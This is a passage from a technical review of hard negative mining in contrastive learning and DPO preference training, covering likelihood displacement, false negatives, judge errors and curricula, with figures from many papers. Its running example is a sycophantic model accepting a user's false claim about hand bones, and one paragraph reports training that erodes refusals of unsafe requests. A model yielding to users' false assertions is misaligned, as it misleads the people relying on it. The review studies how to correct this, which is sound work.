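The benefit also depends on how widely one searches for hard negatives. Deuser, Hausenblas and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing for Efficient Hard Negative Sampling in Contrastive Learning*, trained networks to match photographs of a place taken from different viewpoints. On the harder version of the VIGOR dataset, the network ranked the right match first 36.1% of the time when trained with random negatives and 36.3% when trained with the hardest negatives in each batch. Searching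 the whole dataset for hard negatives raised this to 59.9%. On the CVUSA dataset, where random negatives already gave 97.7%, the same search added one percentage point. An inducer likewise widens the search, because it brings out mistakes that a random sample of ordinary prompts would seldom produce.

### Why the hardest negatives can ruin training

Schroff and colleagues found that always choosing the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, so that every image gets the same embedding. Such a network is useless, but it can have a lower triplet loss than one that tells images apart. If a triplet's squared distance is 0.5 to the positive and 0.3 to the negative, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4. If all the embeddings become identical, both distances are zero and the loss is 0.2. Collapse lowers the loss for every triplet whose negative is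 closer than its positive.

If the negative is at 0.6 instead, the loss is 0.1, and collapse would raise it to 0.2. Schroff and colleagues' solution, semi-hard mining, uses only negatives like this one, which are farther away than the positive but still within the margin.

Wu and colleagues explain why the network drifts towards collapse, where every input gets the same embedding, instead of separating the hard cases. The loss pushes a negative along the line between it and the anchor. When the two embeddings almost coincide, small random errors determine the direction of that line, so successive updates push in different directions and barely separate them. With squared distances, the push also weakens as the negative gets closer, while a distant positive is still pulled strongly towards the anchor.

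The researchers proposed choosing negatives evenly across the range of distances. On a set of product photographs, with a loss they designed, the first search result was correct 37.5% of the time with random negatives, 61.0% with semi-hard negatives and 61.7% with the even spread. With an older contrastive loss, the figures were 49.4% for semi-hard negatives and 39.2% for the even spread, although the researchers say they never found good settings for using the even spread with that loss. The best difficulty seems to depend on the loss.

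Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, found another cause, which they call entanglement. Training changes the network's weights, and a change in the weights affects similar images in similar ways. If the anchor and the negative are almost indistinguishable to the network, moving the anchor towards the positive drags the negative along. Their simple model of this is

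$$\Delta S_{an}^{\text{total}}=\Delta S_{an}+p\,S_{ap}S_{an}\,\Delta S_{ap}$$

where $S_{ap}$ and $S_{an}$ are the anchor's similarities to the positive and the negative, $\Delta$ marks the change that one update would make without entanglement, and $p$ sets the strength of the effect. For illustration, let $S_{ap}=0.5$, $S_{an}=0.9$ and $p=1$, and suppose that the update alone would raise the first similarity by 0.04 and lower the second by 0.01. The total change in $S_{an}$ is −0.01 + 0.45 × 0.04 = +0.008. The negative has moved closer to the anchor, although the update was meant to separate them.

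Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the loss. When a negative is closer than the positive, their version only pushes the negative away and no longer pulls the positive closer. With this loss, training on the hardest negatives worked. On Hotels-50K, where the network must recognise a hotel from a photograph, the first result was correct 29.2% of the time, compared with 18.8% for semi-hard mining. On four other datasets, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 5.5 points. The largest of these gains was on photographs of cars, where the test used car models absent from training. So hard negatives can improve performance beyond the classes that supplied them, at least in image search.

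### Where the analogy with DPO fails

DPO also compares a right answer with a wrong one, and its gradient for a single preference pair is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

$$m=\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

In the first line, the expression in square brackets is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair, and $m$ measures how far training has already moved the model towards the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

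Before training, $m=0$, so DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, whether the model produces the rejected answer 70% of the time or once in a million. InfoNCE would put almost all the weight on the 70% case. If a developer's dataset contains nine easy pairs for every hard one, DPO starts by giving the easy pairs nine tenths of the total weight.

The weights change slowly during training at common settings. In the hand surgeon example, with $\beta=0.1$, raising the probability of "27" from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowering that of "29" from 0.7 to 0.2 reduces the pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.44. For the weight to fall to 0.1, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about 3.5 billion. A change that large is realistic only for long answers, whose probabilities are products over many tokens.

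Hardness therefore has to enter DPO in other ways, such as through the developer's selection of pairs. Keeping only the questions on which the surgeon's claim changes the model's answer is a form of hard negative mining, which the loss won't do automatically.

The other is the overlap between the two answers. If they share nearly all their words, the two gradients inside the brackets are nearly equal and mostly cancel, much as a very close negative in a triplet gives only a weak push. There is also an equivalent of entanglement, since a change meant to lower one answer's probability can lower the other's. But DPO cannot make all answers identical, as a collapsed face network does with images, because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1. Any probability that the two answers in a pair lose between them must go to other answers.

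### When the chosen answer also becomes less likely

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of the chosen answer during preference training. Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists*, observed it with induced errors while training models to call external software tools. They made the rejected answers by telling a model to insert a specific error, such as leaving out a required parameter, into a correct call, so the two calls in each pair differed by only a few tokens. During DPO training, the rejected calls became less likely, as intended, but so did the correct ones, and the gradient shrank towards zero.

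The explanation lies in the words that the two answers share. Cui and colleagues build on an analysis by Pal and colleagues in *Smaug* (2024). To illustrate, the chosen answer might be "The hand has 27 bones in total" and the rejected answer "The hand has 29 bones in total". DPO trains the model to make "bones" more likely after "27" and less likely after "29". The two contexts are so similar that largely the same weights control both predictions.

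Suppose "bones" has a probability of 0.95 after "27" and 0.90 after "29", and training lowers the model's score for "bones" by a small amount $\delta$ in both places. The log-probability of "bones" falls by about $0.05\delta$ in the chosen answer and $0.10\delta$ in the rejected one. The gap between the answers widens and the loss falls, although both answers become less likely. The same can happen at every later word that has a higher probability in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. In a long answer, these small drops can add up to more than the gain from the one word the developer wanted to correct.

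*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows that displacement can move probability from the chosen answer to one with the opposite meaning. The researchers trained a language model to refuse unsafe requests and found that displacement could make it less likely to refuse. Suppose a pair contains two refusals, and the developer has marked the politer one as chosen. Because the refusals are similar, lowering the probability of the rejected one can lower the probability of refusing at all, making the model more likely to comply.

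Very unlikely rejected answers create a different problem. When gradient descent lowers the probability of one token, it also raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely token gains most. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.099 and 0.001. One step of size 1 against the last token raises the first to 0.89 and lowers the second to 0.055. If the second token would have started a better answer, training has made that answer almost half as likely in order to suppress a token that already had a probability of only 0.001. DPO cancels this side effect at the first token where the chosen and rejected answers differ, because it also pushes towards the chosen token there. The side effect remains at later positions in the rejected answer, which the chosen answer never reaches, and it can change the model's output on other texts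 because they share the same weights.

Displacement makes the induced failure rate hard to interpret. The table compares two possible results of training on the surgeon's claim, with $\beta=0.1$.

| | Probability of "27" | Probability of "29" | Any other reply | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| The correct answer becomes likelier | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
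| Both answers become less likely | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.56 |

The last row has the lowest loss. A developer who counts only how often the model says 29 would see failures fall from 70% to 2%, and might not notice that correct answers had halved. The other replies could be evasions, refusals or new errors. Collapse in a face network is easier to spot because the triplet loss stops falling at the margin, whereas the loss here keeps falling. A developer can detect the problem by recording the probability of the chosen answers during training, as well as the gap between chosen and rejected answers.

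### Preventing displacement

The most direct remedy is to reward the model for making the chosen answer likely in absolute terms, not only relative to the rejected answer. The extra loss term in RISE does this.

Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, provide a comparison on a large set of similar pairs. They trained small models to fill gaps in computer programs. The chosen answer was the line that the original programmer had written. The rejected answer came from one of three GPT-5-series models, which the researchers had told to introduce a plausible error, such as a call to a method that does not exist. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on about 100,000 examples in three ways and tested it on Delulu, a benchmark of the same kinds of error:

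| Training | Exact matches on Delulu | After cutting extra lines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| DPO on the pairs | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| ORPO on the pairs | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct lines alone | 61.7% | 61.8% |

ORPO, a method related to DPO, combines ordinary training on the chosen answer with a term that compares it to the rejected one. It needs no reference model, and it worked on the same data on which DPO failed.

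Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's failure to models writing past the end of the gap. This seems to explain little of the failure on Delulu, where cutting each output to the correct number of lines recovered only 1.6 points (last column of the table). Displacement is a plausible explanation because many of the pairs differ by a single name, but the researchers don't report the probabilities that would confirm it. Fine-tuning without the rejected answers came within a point of ORPO, so most of ORPO's improvement came from showing the model correct code rather than from the rejected answers.

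Cui and colleagues adopted KTO, a loss that gives the chosen and rejected answers separate weights. They show that when the chosen answer has the larger weight, training raises the score of the correct token instead of lowering it. After KTO training, Llama-3.1-8B's average score for choosing the right tool and filling in its parameters rose from 64.7 to 73.4. The main results compare KTO with untrained models and with models that other researchers had trained, so they do not show how much of the gain came from using KTO instead of DPO.

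A developer can also remove the pairs most likely to cause the loss of refusals. *Unintentional Unalignment* introduces a score, CHES, that measures how similar the two answers are in the model's internal representations. Filtering out the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss. The paper's general advice is to use pairs whose two answers are clearly distinct.

This advice conflicts with a common aim of inducing errors, which is to isolate the mistake. RISE changes as little as possible for this reason, so a similarity filter could discard its most precise examples. For such pairs, adding a term that protects the chosen answer seems better than filtering. DPO does not always fail on close copies. In Rao and colleagues' DPO experiments, training on SeaPO's rewritten answers gave an average score 4.6 points higher than training on the dataset's original pairs, in which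 the rejected answer was sometimes as good as the chosen one.

### How wrong the rejected answer should be

Rao and colleagues also tested how severe the inserted errors should be. They asked for rewrites at four levels, from minor (few errors) to critical (almost entirely wrong), and trained Qwen2.5-7B on each level. Qwen2.5-72B scored the quality of the rewrites.

| Severity | Quality of the rejected answers | Average of seven scores | MATH | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, best answer ranked first |
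|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 64.3 | 47.2 | 72.5 | 42.4 |
| Minor | 7.30 | 66.4 | 57.3 | 64.4 | 49.8 |
| Moderate | 7.05 | 67.4 | 56.7 | 67.6 | 52.3 |
| Major | 6.51 | 68.5 | 56.6 | 70.8 | 55.6 |
| Critical | 3.46 | 64.4 | 53.3 | 62.1 | 45.7 |

On average, major errors helped most. Critical errors hardly helped, probably because the model could already distinguish an almost entirely wrong answer from a good one and so had little to learn from comparing them.

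But the best level varies by task. Minor errors gave the highest score on MATH, while scores on school arithmetic (GSM8K) fell at every level. TruthfulQA accounts for two of the seven scores and much of the improvement. Without it, the averages are 69.7 before training and 70.2, 70.7, 71.3 and 68.8 for the four levels. The levels rank in the same order, but major errors gain only 1.6 points over no training.

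The type of error the model inserted mattered about as much as its severity. SeaPO's usual mixture of named error types scored 1.7 points higher than major errors of no specified type, which is close to the difference between minor and major errors. Severity is also an imperfect measure of hardness. A rewrite with one small error may not be a hard negative, because the model might never have produced that error unprompted. Rao and colleagues usually trained with KTO, so their results may understate the risk of minor errors under DPO, where close copies are most likely to cause displacement.

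A model trained on errors that are too obvious can also learn the wrong lesson. In an early version of Erfanian and colleagues' method, the models that wrote the errors used invented names beginning with "Fake" or "Bogus". The researchers warn that a model trained on these errors learns to avoid the telltale words instead of the underlying mistake, so they rewrote the instructions to ask for plausible names.

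Erfanian and colleagues measured difficulty by showing each wrong completion to three smaller GPT models, without saying that it might be wrong, and counting how many accepted it. They used these counts to form easy, medium and hard groups of 5,000 examples each, with the same mix of programming languages and error types. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained separately on each group, got 32.7% exact matches on Delulu with the easy group, 37.4% with the medium and 37.7% with the hard. A second measure, which gives credit for nearly correct text, was highest for the medium group, at 0.721, compared with 0.692 for easy and 0.708 for hard. They conclude that, for most error types, the most useful examples are those on which the GPT models disagree.

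The evidence for that conclusion is thin. There were only three judges, and under the published cut-offs a completion that fooled one was medium and a completion that fooled two or three was hard, so the judges also disagreed about some of the hard examples. Most of the gain in exact matches came from false import statements, where the hard group did best on both measures. Training on any of the three groups left the model below its untrained score of 42.9%. A separate run on 5,000 examples chosen without regard to difficulty scored 18.7%, so results from small training sets evidently varied for reasons other than difficulty.

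The experiment also addressed a different question from Rao and colleagues'. Its models trained only on the correct lines, and the wrong completions were used only to find gaps where a mistake is easy to make. The results therefore suggest which situations to train on, but offer little evidence about how wrong a rejected answer should be. The choice of situations also mattered only when data was scarce. In an earlier run with 16,589 examples per group, the three groups finished within a point of one another.

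## What the induced sample leaves out and what it mislabels

Whatever difficulty a developer chooses, the training pairs contain only failures that the inducer brought out, so they leave out any failure mode it never reached. The pairs may also include acceptable answers mislabelled as failures, and this becomes more likely as the rejected answers get harder.

### How much one inducer can fix

A model's natural failure rate $F$ is a sum over its failure modes:

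$$F=\sum_m w_m f_m$$

Here $w_m$ is the share of ordinary inputs that present mode $m$'s kind of situation, and $f_m$ is how often the model fails in that situation. The formula assumes that every input belongs to exactly one mode.

This hypothetical example covers only conversations in which the user gets a fact wrong, and it assumes three kinds. In 50% of them (mode A), the user contradicts the model outright, as the hand surgeon does. In 30% (mode B), the user reports that colleagues or a textbook disagree. In 20% (mode C), the user builds the mistake into a longer question about something else. The model accepts the mistake 10% of the time in A and B and 20% of the time in C, so its natural failure rate is 5% + 3% + 4% = 12%.

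The developer now trains on A alone and cuts A's failure rate from 10% to 1%. A test that uses the same inducer shows a 90% improvement. But B and C contribute as many failures as before, so the natural rate falls only to 7.5%, an improvement of 37.5%. Even a perfect fix for A would leave it at 7%.

| | Share of inputs | Failure rate before | After, if only A improves | After, if B improves equally |
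|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A | 50% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Mode B | 30% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Mode C | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| All inputs | 100% | 12% | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| Natural improvement | | | 37.5% | 60% |

The last column shows what happens if B has the same cause as A, for instance because both come from giving too much weight to any assertion in the prompt. The natural rate then falls to 4.8% with the same training data. The induced test shows a 90% improvement either way, so the developer cannot use it to work out which column applies. If the causes only partly overlap, and B's rate falls a third as far as A's, to 7%, the natural rate is 6.6%. Training can also make another mode worse. If only A improves and C's rate rises from 20% to 30%, the natural rate is 9.5%, and nearly half of the gain is lost.

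The example assumes, in the inducer's favour, that induced conversations in mode A resemble ordinary ones. A developer will usually choose wording that induces the failure fairly reliably, so the model might fail in 70% of the induced conversations before training and 7% afterwards. That is also a 90% reduction, but the failure rate may not fall by the same proportion when ordinary users contradict the model less forcefully.

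### Why weighting the pairs does not fill the gap

The standard remedy for an unrepresentative sample is to give some examples more weight than others. Liu, Wang and Li (2024) explain in *Bayesian Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* that the correct weight is an example's frequency in the population of interest divided by its frequency in the sample.

Of every 12 natural failures in the example, 5 come from A, 3 from B and 4 from C. Suppose an inducer yields 1,000 preference pairs, 900 from A and 100 from B. To match the natural proportions, each A pair needs a weight of (5/12) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.46, and each B pair a weight of (3/12) ÷ 0.1 = 2.5. The weight for C would be (4/12) ÷ 0, which is undefined, and there are no C pairs to apply it to. The weights therefore add up to only about 667, and the missing 333 are C's share. Rescaling them to add up to 1,000 would hide this gap, but the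 sample would still contain no pairs from C.

The developer also needs to know the natural shares to calculate these weights, and estimating the share of undiscovered modes is a separate problem. Robinson and colleagues' method for emphasising hard negatives also cannot bring in an example that the data lacks, whatever its settings, because it multiplies each example's hardness by how common the example is in the data. To train on mode C, a developer has to collect failures from it, either with another inducer or from ordinary use.

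### Acceptable examples treated as wrong

Contrastive learning often works without labels. For each anchor, the network gets a positive, usually an altered copy of the same image, and a set of negatives drawn at random from the whole dataset, so some negatives belong to the anchor's class. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the anchor is a photograph of a dog, a wolf is a hard negative, and another dog is a false negative. Training should push the wolf away from the anchor, but it also pushes away the other dog.

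Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, devised a correction that does not need to identify the false negatives. Suppose that a random example has probability $\eta$ of sharing the anchor's class. The distribution of all examples, $p$, is then a mixture of the distribution within that class, $p^+$, and the distribution outside it, $p^-$:

$$p=\eta\,p^+ + (1-\eta)\,p^-\quad\text{so}\quad p^-=\frac{p-\eta\,p^+}{1-\eta}$$

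The network can sample from $p$ and, by altering the anchor, approximately from $p^+$. Subtracting one average from the other therefore gives an estimate for the true negatives. In the simplest version, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}}=-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+N g}$$

$$g=\max\left\{\frac{1}{1-\eta}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_j/\tau}-\eta\,e^{s_+/\tau}\right),\;e^{-1/\tau}\right\}$$

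The loss and its other symbols are the same as in InfoNCE, except that $Ng$ replaces the sum over the negatives. The term $e^{-1/\tau}$ is the smallest value the true average could have, and it prevents the subtraction from producing a negative number.

Suppose there are ten negatives, $\eta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.5$. Nine have a similarity of 0, so each contributes $e^0=1$. The tenth belongs to the anchor's class and, like the positive, has a similarity of 0.8, so it contributes $e^{1.6}\approx 4.95$. The average is 1.395. Subtracting 0.1 × 4.95 leaves 0.9, and dividing by 0.9 gives 1, which is the average of the nine true negatives. The correction is exact because the batch contains the expected number of false negatives. If it contained none, $g$ would be 0.56, below the true value of 1.

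On the STL10 photographs, this change raised the accuracy of a standard method by 4.26%. On a set with 100 classes, where only about one random negative in 100 is false, accuracy rose from 73.6% to 74.6%. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) points out that the correction uses a single value of $\eta$ for all examples. If dogs make up 30% of the photographs and wolves 2%, a value of 0.1 corrects too little for dogs and too much for wolves. *I-Con* (2025) objects that the corrected scores no longer form a probability distribution, and proposes building the uncertainty into the training target instead.

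### Why harder negatives are more often false

Examples from the anchor's own class usually resemble the anchor, so a search for similar examples tends to find them. Suppose that 10% of candidates share the anchor's class and have a similarity of 0.8 to it, and the other 90% have a similarity of 0.2. Under Robinson and colleagues' sampling rule, which favours similar examples more strongly as $\kappa$ rises, 10% of the selected negatives are false at $\kappa=0$, 27% at $\kappa=2$ and 69% at $\kappa=5$.

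Robinson and colleagues therefore combined hard sampling with the debiasing correction. On STL10, the combination gave the highest accuracy, while either technique alone gave a smaller gain over the standard method. For sentences, they had to omit the correction because it made training with hard negatives numerically unstable.

DPO can't use this correction directly, because the correction adjusts an average over many negatives and a preference pair has only one rejected answer. The developer has to find the mislabelled answers individually or accept some noise.

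### False negatives in text retrieval

The clearest measurements come from systems that find passages to answer a question. A common training dataset, MS MARCO, has 8.8 million passages but only about 1.1 marked as relevant per question, because its labellers saw only a few passages found by an existing search system. Developers get hard negatives by taking a search system's top results and treating any unmarked passage as wrong.

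In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) took 100 questions and examined the passages their system ranked highest among those not marked as relevant. About 70% answered the question or were highly relevant to it. Training the system to treat such passages as irrelevant, as "hard negatives", lowered its score from 33.3 to 26.0 on a 100-point scale that rewards placing a relevant passage near the top. The researchers then kept only the passages that a cross-encoder, a slower and more accurate model that reads the question and passage together, scored below 0.1 for relevance. This removed most of the false negatives (relevant passages treated as irrelevant), and training on the remaining hard negatives raised the score to 36.4.

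Unfiltered hard negatives don't always do harm. *Condenser* (2021) reports decent improvements from them, even when starting from an ordinary language model, and suggests that its own search system found better negatives. The share of false negatives therefore seems to depend on how a developer searches for hard negatives.

Filtering out false negatives is now common. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) describes using cross-encoders and language models to catch them. For *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026), a multilingual dataset, the researchers retrieve 200 candidates per question by matching words and publish a cross-encoder's scores with the selected negatives, so that users can apply their own filter. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes another approach, choosing negatives of moderate similarity, which are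 less likely to be false.

A developer can also relabel false negatives instead of removing them. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, had GPT-4o-mini look for passages wrongly treated as negatives and GPT-4o check what it found. According to their table of results, 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO training examples, or 67%, contained at least one, although their text gives 56%. In a dataset of scientific papers, the share was about 3%. They compared three ways of using this information, scoring each on 16 retrieval tests:

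| Treatment of the false negatives | Average, all 16 tests | Average, 7 tests on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Discard the whole training example | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| Discard only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Relabelling false negatives helped most, especially on unfamiliar data. A false negative is a good answer that was not labelled as correct in the dataset, so discarding it wastes information.

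### Answers that are right for another prompt

In a preference pair, the prompt determines whether an answer is wrong. The usual count of 27 bones in the hand leaves out the sesamoids, small bones embedded in tendons, and most people have two at the base of the thumb. So "29" is wrong for the ordinary question but right if the user asks for a count that includes those two. A pair that rejects "29" for the ordinary question doesn't cover the other question, but training on it may make "29" less likely there too, because the model uses the same weights for both.

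Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, address this by using the same failure in two pairs. They worked with instructions that a program can check, such as a request for exactly two bullet points, and proceeded as follows:

1. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, answers 2,000 prompts three times each. The researchers look for answers that satisfy some but not all of the instructions, especially those that satisfy at least half.
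2. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, explains what went wrong, and the small model rewrites its answer. If the new answer satisfies every instruction, the two answers become an ordinary, or forward, pair. This gave 1,443 pairs.
3. Gemini writes a new prompt for which the failed answer would have been correct, such as a request for three bullet points. The failed answer becomes the chosen one for that prompt, and the corrected answer becomes the rejected one.
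4. A further check with Gemini keeps this reverse pair only if the failed answer is truthful, complete and clearly better for the new prompt. Of 316 candidates, 282 passed.

The researchers then trained the small model on all 1,725 pairs with ordinary DPO and tested it on 146 new cases by comparing the per-token DPO log-ratios of the two answers. Under the new prompts, the model should have moved towards the originally failed answer. After training on forward pairs alone, it did so in only 6.8% of cases. Adding the reverse pairs raised this to 62.3%, and the model still ranked the answers correctly under every original prompt. Adding 282 copies of forward pairs instead left the figure at 6.8%, and adding 282 reverse pairs made by mechanically altering the original instructions raised it only to 32.9%.

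The log-ratio measures change from the starting model, not which answer is more likely, so the 6.8% does not mean that the model now answered the other prompts wrongly. The average margin in favour of the right answer was only 0.011 with the reverse pairs, compared with −0.349 without them, so these pairs mostly cancelled an unwanted shift rather than creating a strong preference for the right answer.

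Tests of the models' actual output suggest that the shift matters. The table's first three rows come from a test of instruction following in three-turn conversations, and the last two come from IFBench, a test with checkable instructions.

| | Untrained | Forward pairs only | With reverse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, turn 1 | 85.7 | 87.2 | 87.9 |
| Conversation, turn 2 | 78.1 | 75.8 | 79.2 |
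| Conversation, turn 3 | 69.5 | 66.1 | 70.5 |
| IFBench, average score | 33.6 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| IFBench, tokens per answer | 1,584 | 5,920 | 2,565 |

Training on forward pairs alone improved the first turn but made later ones worse, and it nearly quadrupled the length of the model's answers. Adding reverse pairs raised every score above the untrained model's. Some of the gains are less secure than they appear in the table. An earlier checkpoint of the forward-only model scored 36.2 on IFBench, higher than the model with reverse pairs. On another test, IFEval, the advantage of the reverse pairs was 2.9 points in the main run but averaged only 1.0 over three repeated runs. Increasing the reverse pairs from about 20 to 30 per 100 forward pairs lowered the IFBench score to 32.8.

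Wang and colleagues do not make reverse pairs from factual errors, mathematical errors, hallucinations or unsafe answers, because this would train the model to prefer them. More than half of the reverse pairs concerned format or structure. Developers induce many failures of the excluded kinds, so the method does not apply to much of their data.

A reverse pair could still help with sycophancy, where the same reply can be right or wrong depending on what the user has said. In the reverse pair for the surgeon example, the surgeon would explain that the count includes two sesamoids, so "29" would be the chosen answer and "27" the rejected one. A model that had learned to ignore surgeons would get this pair wrong. The true premises that Khayatan and colleagues included in their training data have a similar purpose.

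### Errors by the judge

A person or, more often, another model has to decide which answers are failures. Suppose this judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers. If the model fails on 12% of ordinary inputs, the judge flags 15.2% of answers, and 29% of those flags are wrong. If the surgeon's claim makes the model fail 70% of the time, only about 2% of the flags are wrong. Inducing failures therefore produces cleaner labels than waiting for them to occur.

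The same judge also makes the improvement look smaller than it is. In the three-mode example, the true natural rate falls from 12% to 7.5%, a 37.5% reduction, but the judge's figure falls from 15.2% to 11.4%, a reduction of only 25%. Errors concentrated in one mode can instead make the improvement look larger. If the judge is perfect on A and B but misses every failure in C, the measured rate falls from 8% to 3.5%, a 56% reduction. Failures in C would also never enter the training data, even if an inducer produced them.

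Retrieval research shows that a weak judge can do more harm than good. In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had open models of different sizes relabel or remove false negatives, then trained the same search model on each version of the data. The search model's average score was 0.508 with the original labels, 0.501 after relabelling by an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.521 after relabelling by a 32-billion-parameter one. The smaller judge made far more changes, relabelling 3.1 of the ten negatives per question as positives and removing 3.9, compared with 1.6 and 2.2 for the larger judge.

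Neither judge agreed closely with people. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the smaller model scored 0.31 and the larger 0.37. In Thakur and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32 and GPT-4o 0.39, yet relabelling by GPT-4o-mini alone improved the search model. A judge's agreement with people therefore isn't enough to tell whether its labels will help, so a developer also needs to check the trained model.

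Thakur and colleagues give examples of mistakes on both sides. One question was which magazine was about food, *Latin Mass Magazine* or *Saveur*, and GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third magazine, *Food & Wine*. Another was when the world's leading ice hockey league began. The passage marked as relevant gave 1997, the founding date of a single team, while a supposed negative correctly gave 1917.

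Wang and colleagues checked their labels with reviewers who did not know which answer had originally failed. The reviewers' majority vote matched the labelled preference in 99% of 200 reverse pairs. This is much better agreement than in the retrieval studies, but the pairs were easier to judge because the researchers had already discarded every case with an unclear preference.

Qu and colleagues' filter is similarly strict, because it discards passages whose relevance is uncertain. Strictness reduces labelling errors but also changes which failures remain. If failures in mode C are the hardest to judge, a strict filter will remove most of them, and the training data will again consist mainly of A and B.

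## The order of examples and repeated rounds of mining

After choosing which pairs to use, a developer must still decide when to show them to the model. FaceNet's embeddings collapsed when the network was trained on the hardest negatives early in training, which suggests starting with easier ones. Training also changes which examples are hard, so failures collected at the start go out of date.

### Starting with easy examples

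Curriculum learning means training on easy examples before hard ones. *Teaching with Lies* (Pandit, Vinod and colleagues, 2025) used it to train small models to detect hallucinations in question answering. The training data was 17,000 preference pairs from two datasets, MedHallu (medical questions) and HaluEval, with hallucinations designed to be convincing. MiniCheck, a separate fact-checking model, estimated the probability that the accompanying text supported each hallucination. A high probability meant that the hallucination was hard to spot. The researchers discarded hallucinations that scored below 0.25 and ran DPO on the rest, from the lowest score to the highest.

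The table gives F1 scores for flagging hallucinations.

| Model and training | MedHallu | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, untrained | 10.8 | 36.6 |
| Random negatives | 52.8 | 44.6 |
| Easy to hard | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 49.9 | 72.6 |
| Random negatives | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| Easy to hard | 75.9 | 75.3 |

The schedule appears to add between 6.5 and 16.5 points to plain DPO. On HaluEval, however, plain DPO left the 3B model worse than no training, so most of the schedule's 12.2-point advantage there comes from avoiding that drop. The paper describes its baseline as "random selection of negative samples", so it is unclear whether the baseline used different hallucinations or the same ones in a different order. Removing the 0.25 cut-off lowered the 3B model's average only from 75.6 to 74.3, so the cut-off explains little of the difference.

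The range of the training data mattered too. When Pandit and colleagues trained the 3B model on MedHallu alone, it scored 62.7 on HaluEval, about ten points below the untrained model.

### Leaving out the difficult examples

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, separated the effect of ordering examples from that of selecting them. To measure difficulty, they trained a model on half of a preference dataset and computed the DPO loss on each pair in the other half, averaging over three runs. A high loss means the model still ranks the two answers wrongly, or only just correctly, after learning from other pairs.

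They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two general datasets, using all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to difficult, or only the easiest 50% to 60% in random order. The models trained in sorted order improved until training reached the difficult pairs, then got worse. Training on the easy pairs worked about as well in random order as in sorted order, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the difficult ones.

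Mislabelling doesn't seem to be the main reason the difficult pairs did harm. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, though swapping would also make little difference if the two answers in many of those pairs were equally good. Larger models could use more of the data, with the best share to keep rising from 64% for a 3B model to 81% for a 14B one.

*Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with pairs made from a model's own answers. The model answers each prompt five times, a reward model scores the answers, and the best and worst become the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers called a prompt difficult if the model's answers to it had a low average score, and compared the hardest quarter of prompts with equally large random samples of the rest. The table shows how often each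 model's answers beat a reference model's on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, adjusted for length.

| Training prompts | Tulu-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 17.6% | 23.8% |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2% | 26.0% | 34.3% |
| Random easier prompts | 29.5% | 28.6% | 34.8% |

The gap almost disappeared for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was the strongest of the three before training. Order again made little difference. Tulu reached 34.4% on the full set in random order and 33.8% in easy-to-hard order. It reached 38.9% when the researchers kept only the easiest 30% of prompts.

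Neither study tested whether a particular failure went away. The difficult pairs may be the ones that contain the failure a developer is trying to remove. With Gao and colleagues' measure, this is especially likely for rare failures. If only a few pairs show a user who builds a mistaken figure into a longer question, the model learns little about that situation from the other half of the data, so those pairs will have a high loss. Filtering them out could raise the model's average score while making the fix narrower.

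### When the model never answers correctly

Some prompts are so hard that the model's own samples contain nothing to prefer. If the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the probability that $n$ samples include at least one right answer and one wrong one is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

With three samples, this is 75% when $p=0.5$, 27% when $p=0.1$ and 3% when $p=0.01$. Taking sixteen samples raises the last figure to 15%. When $p=0$, it is 0% for any number of samples.

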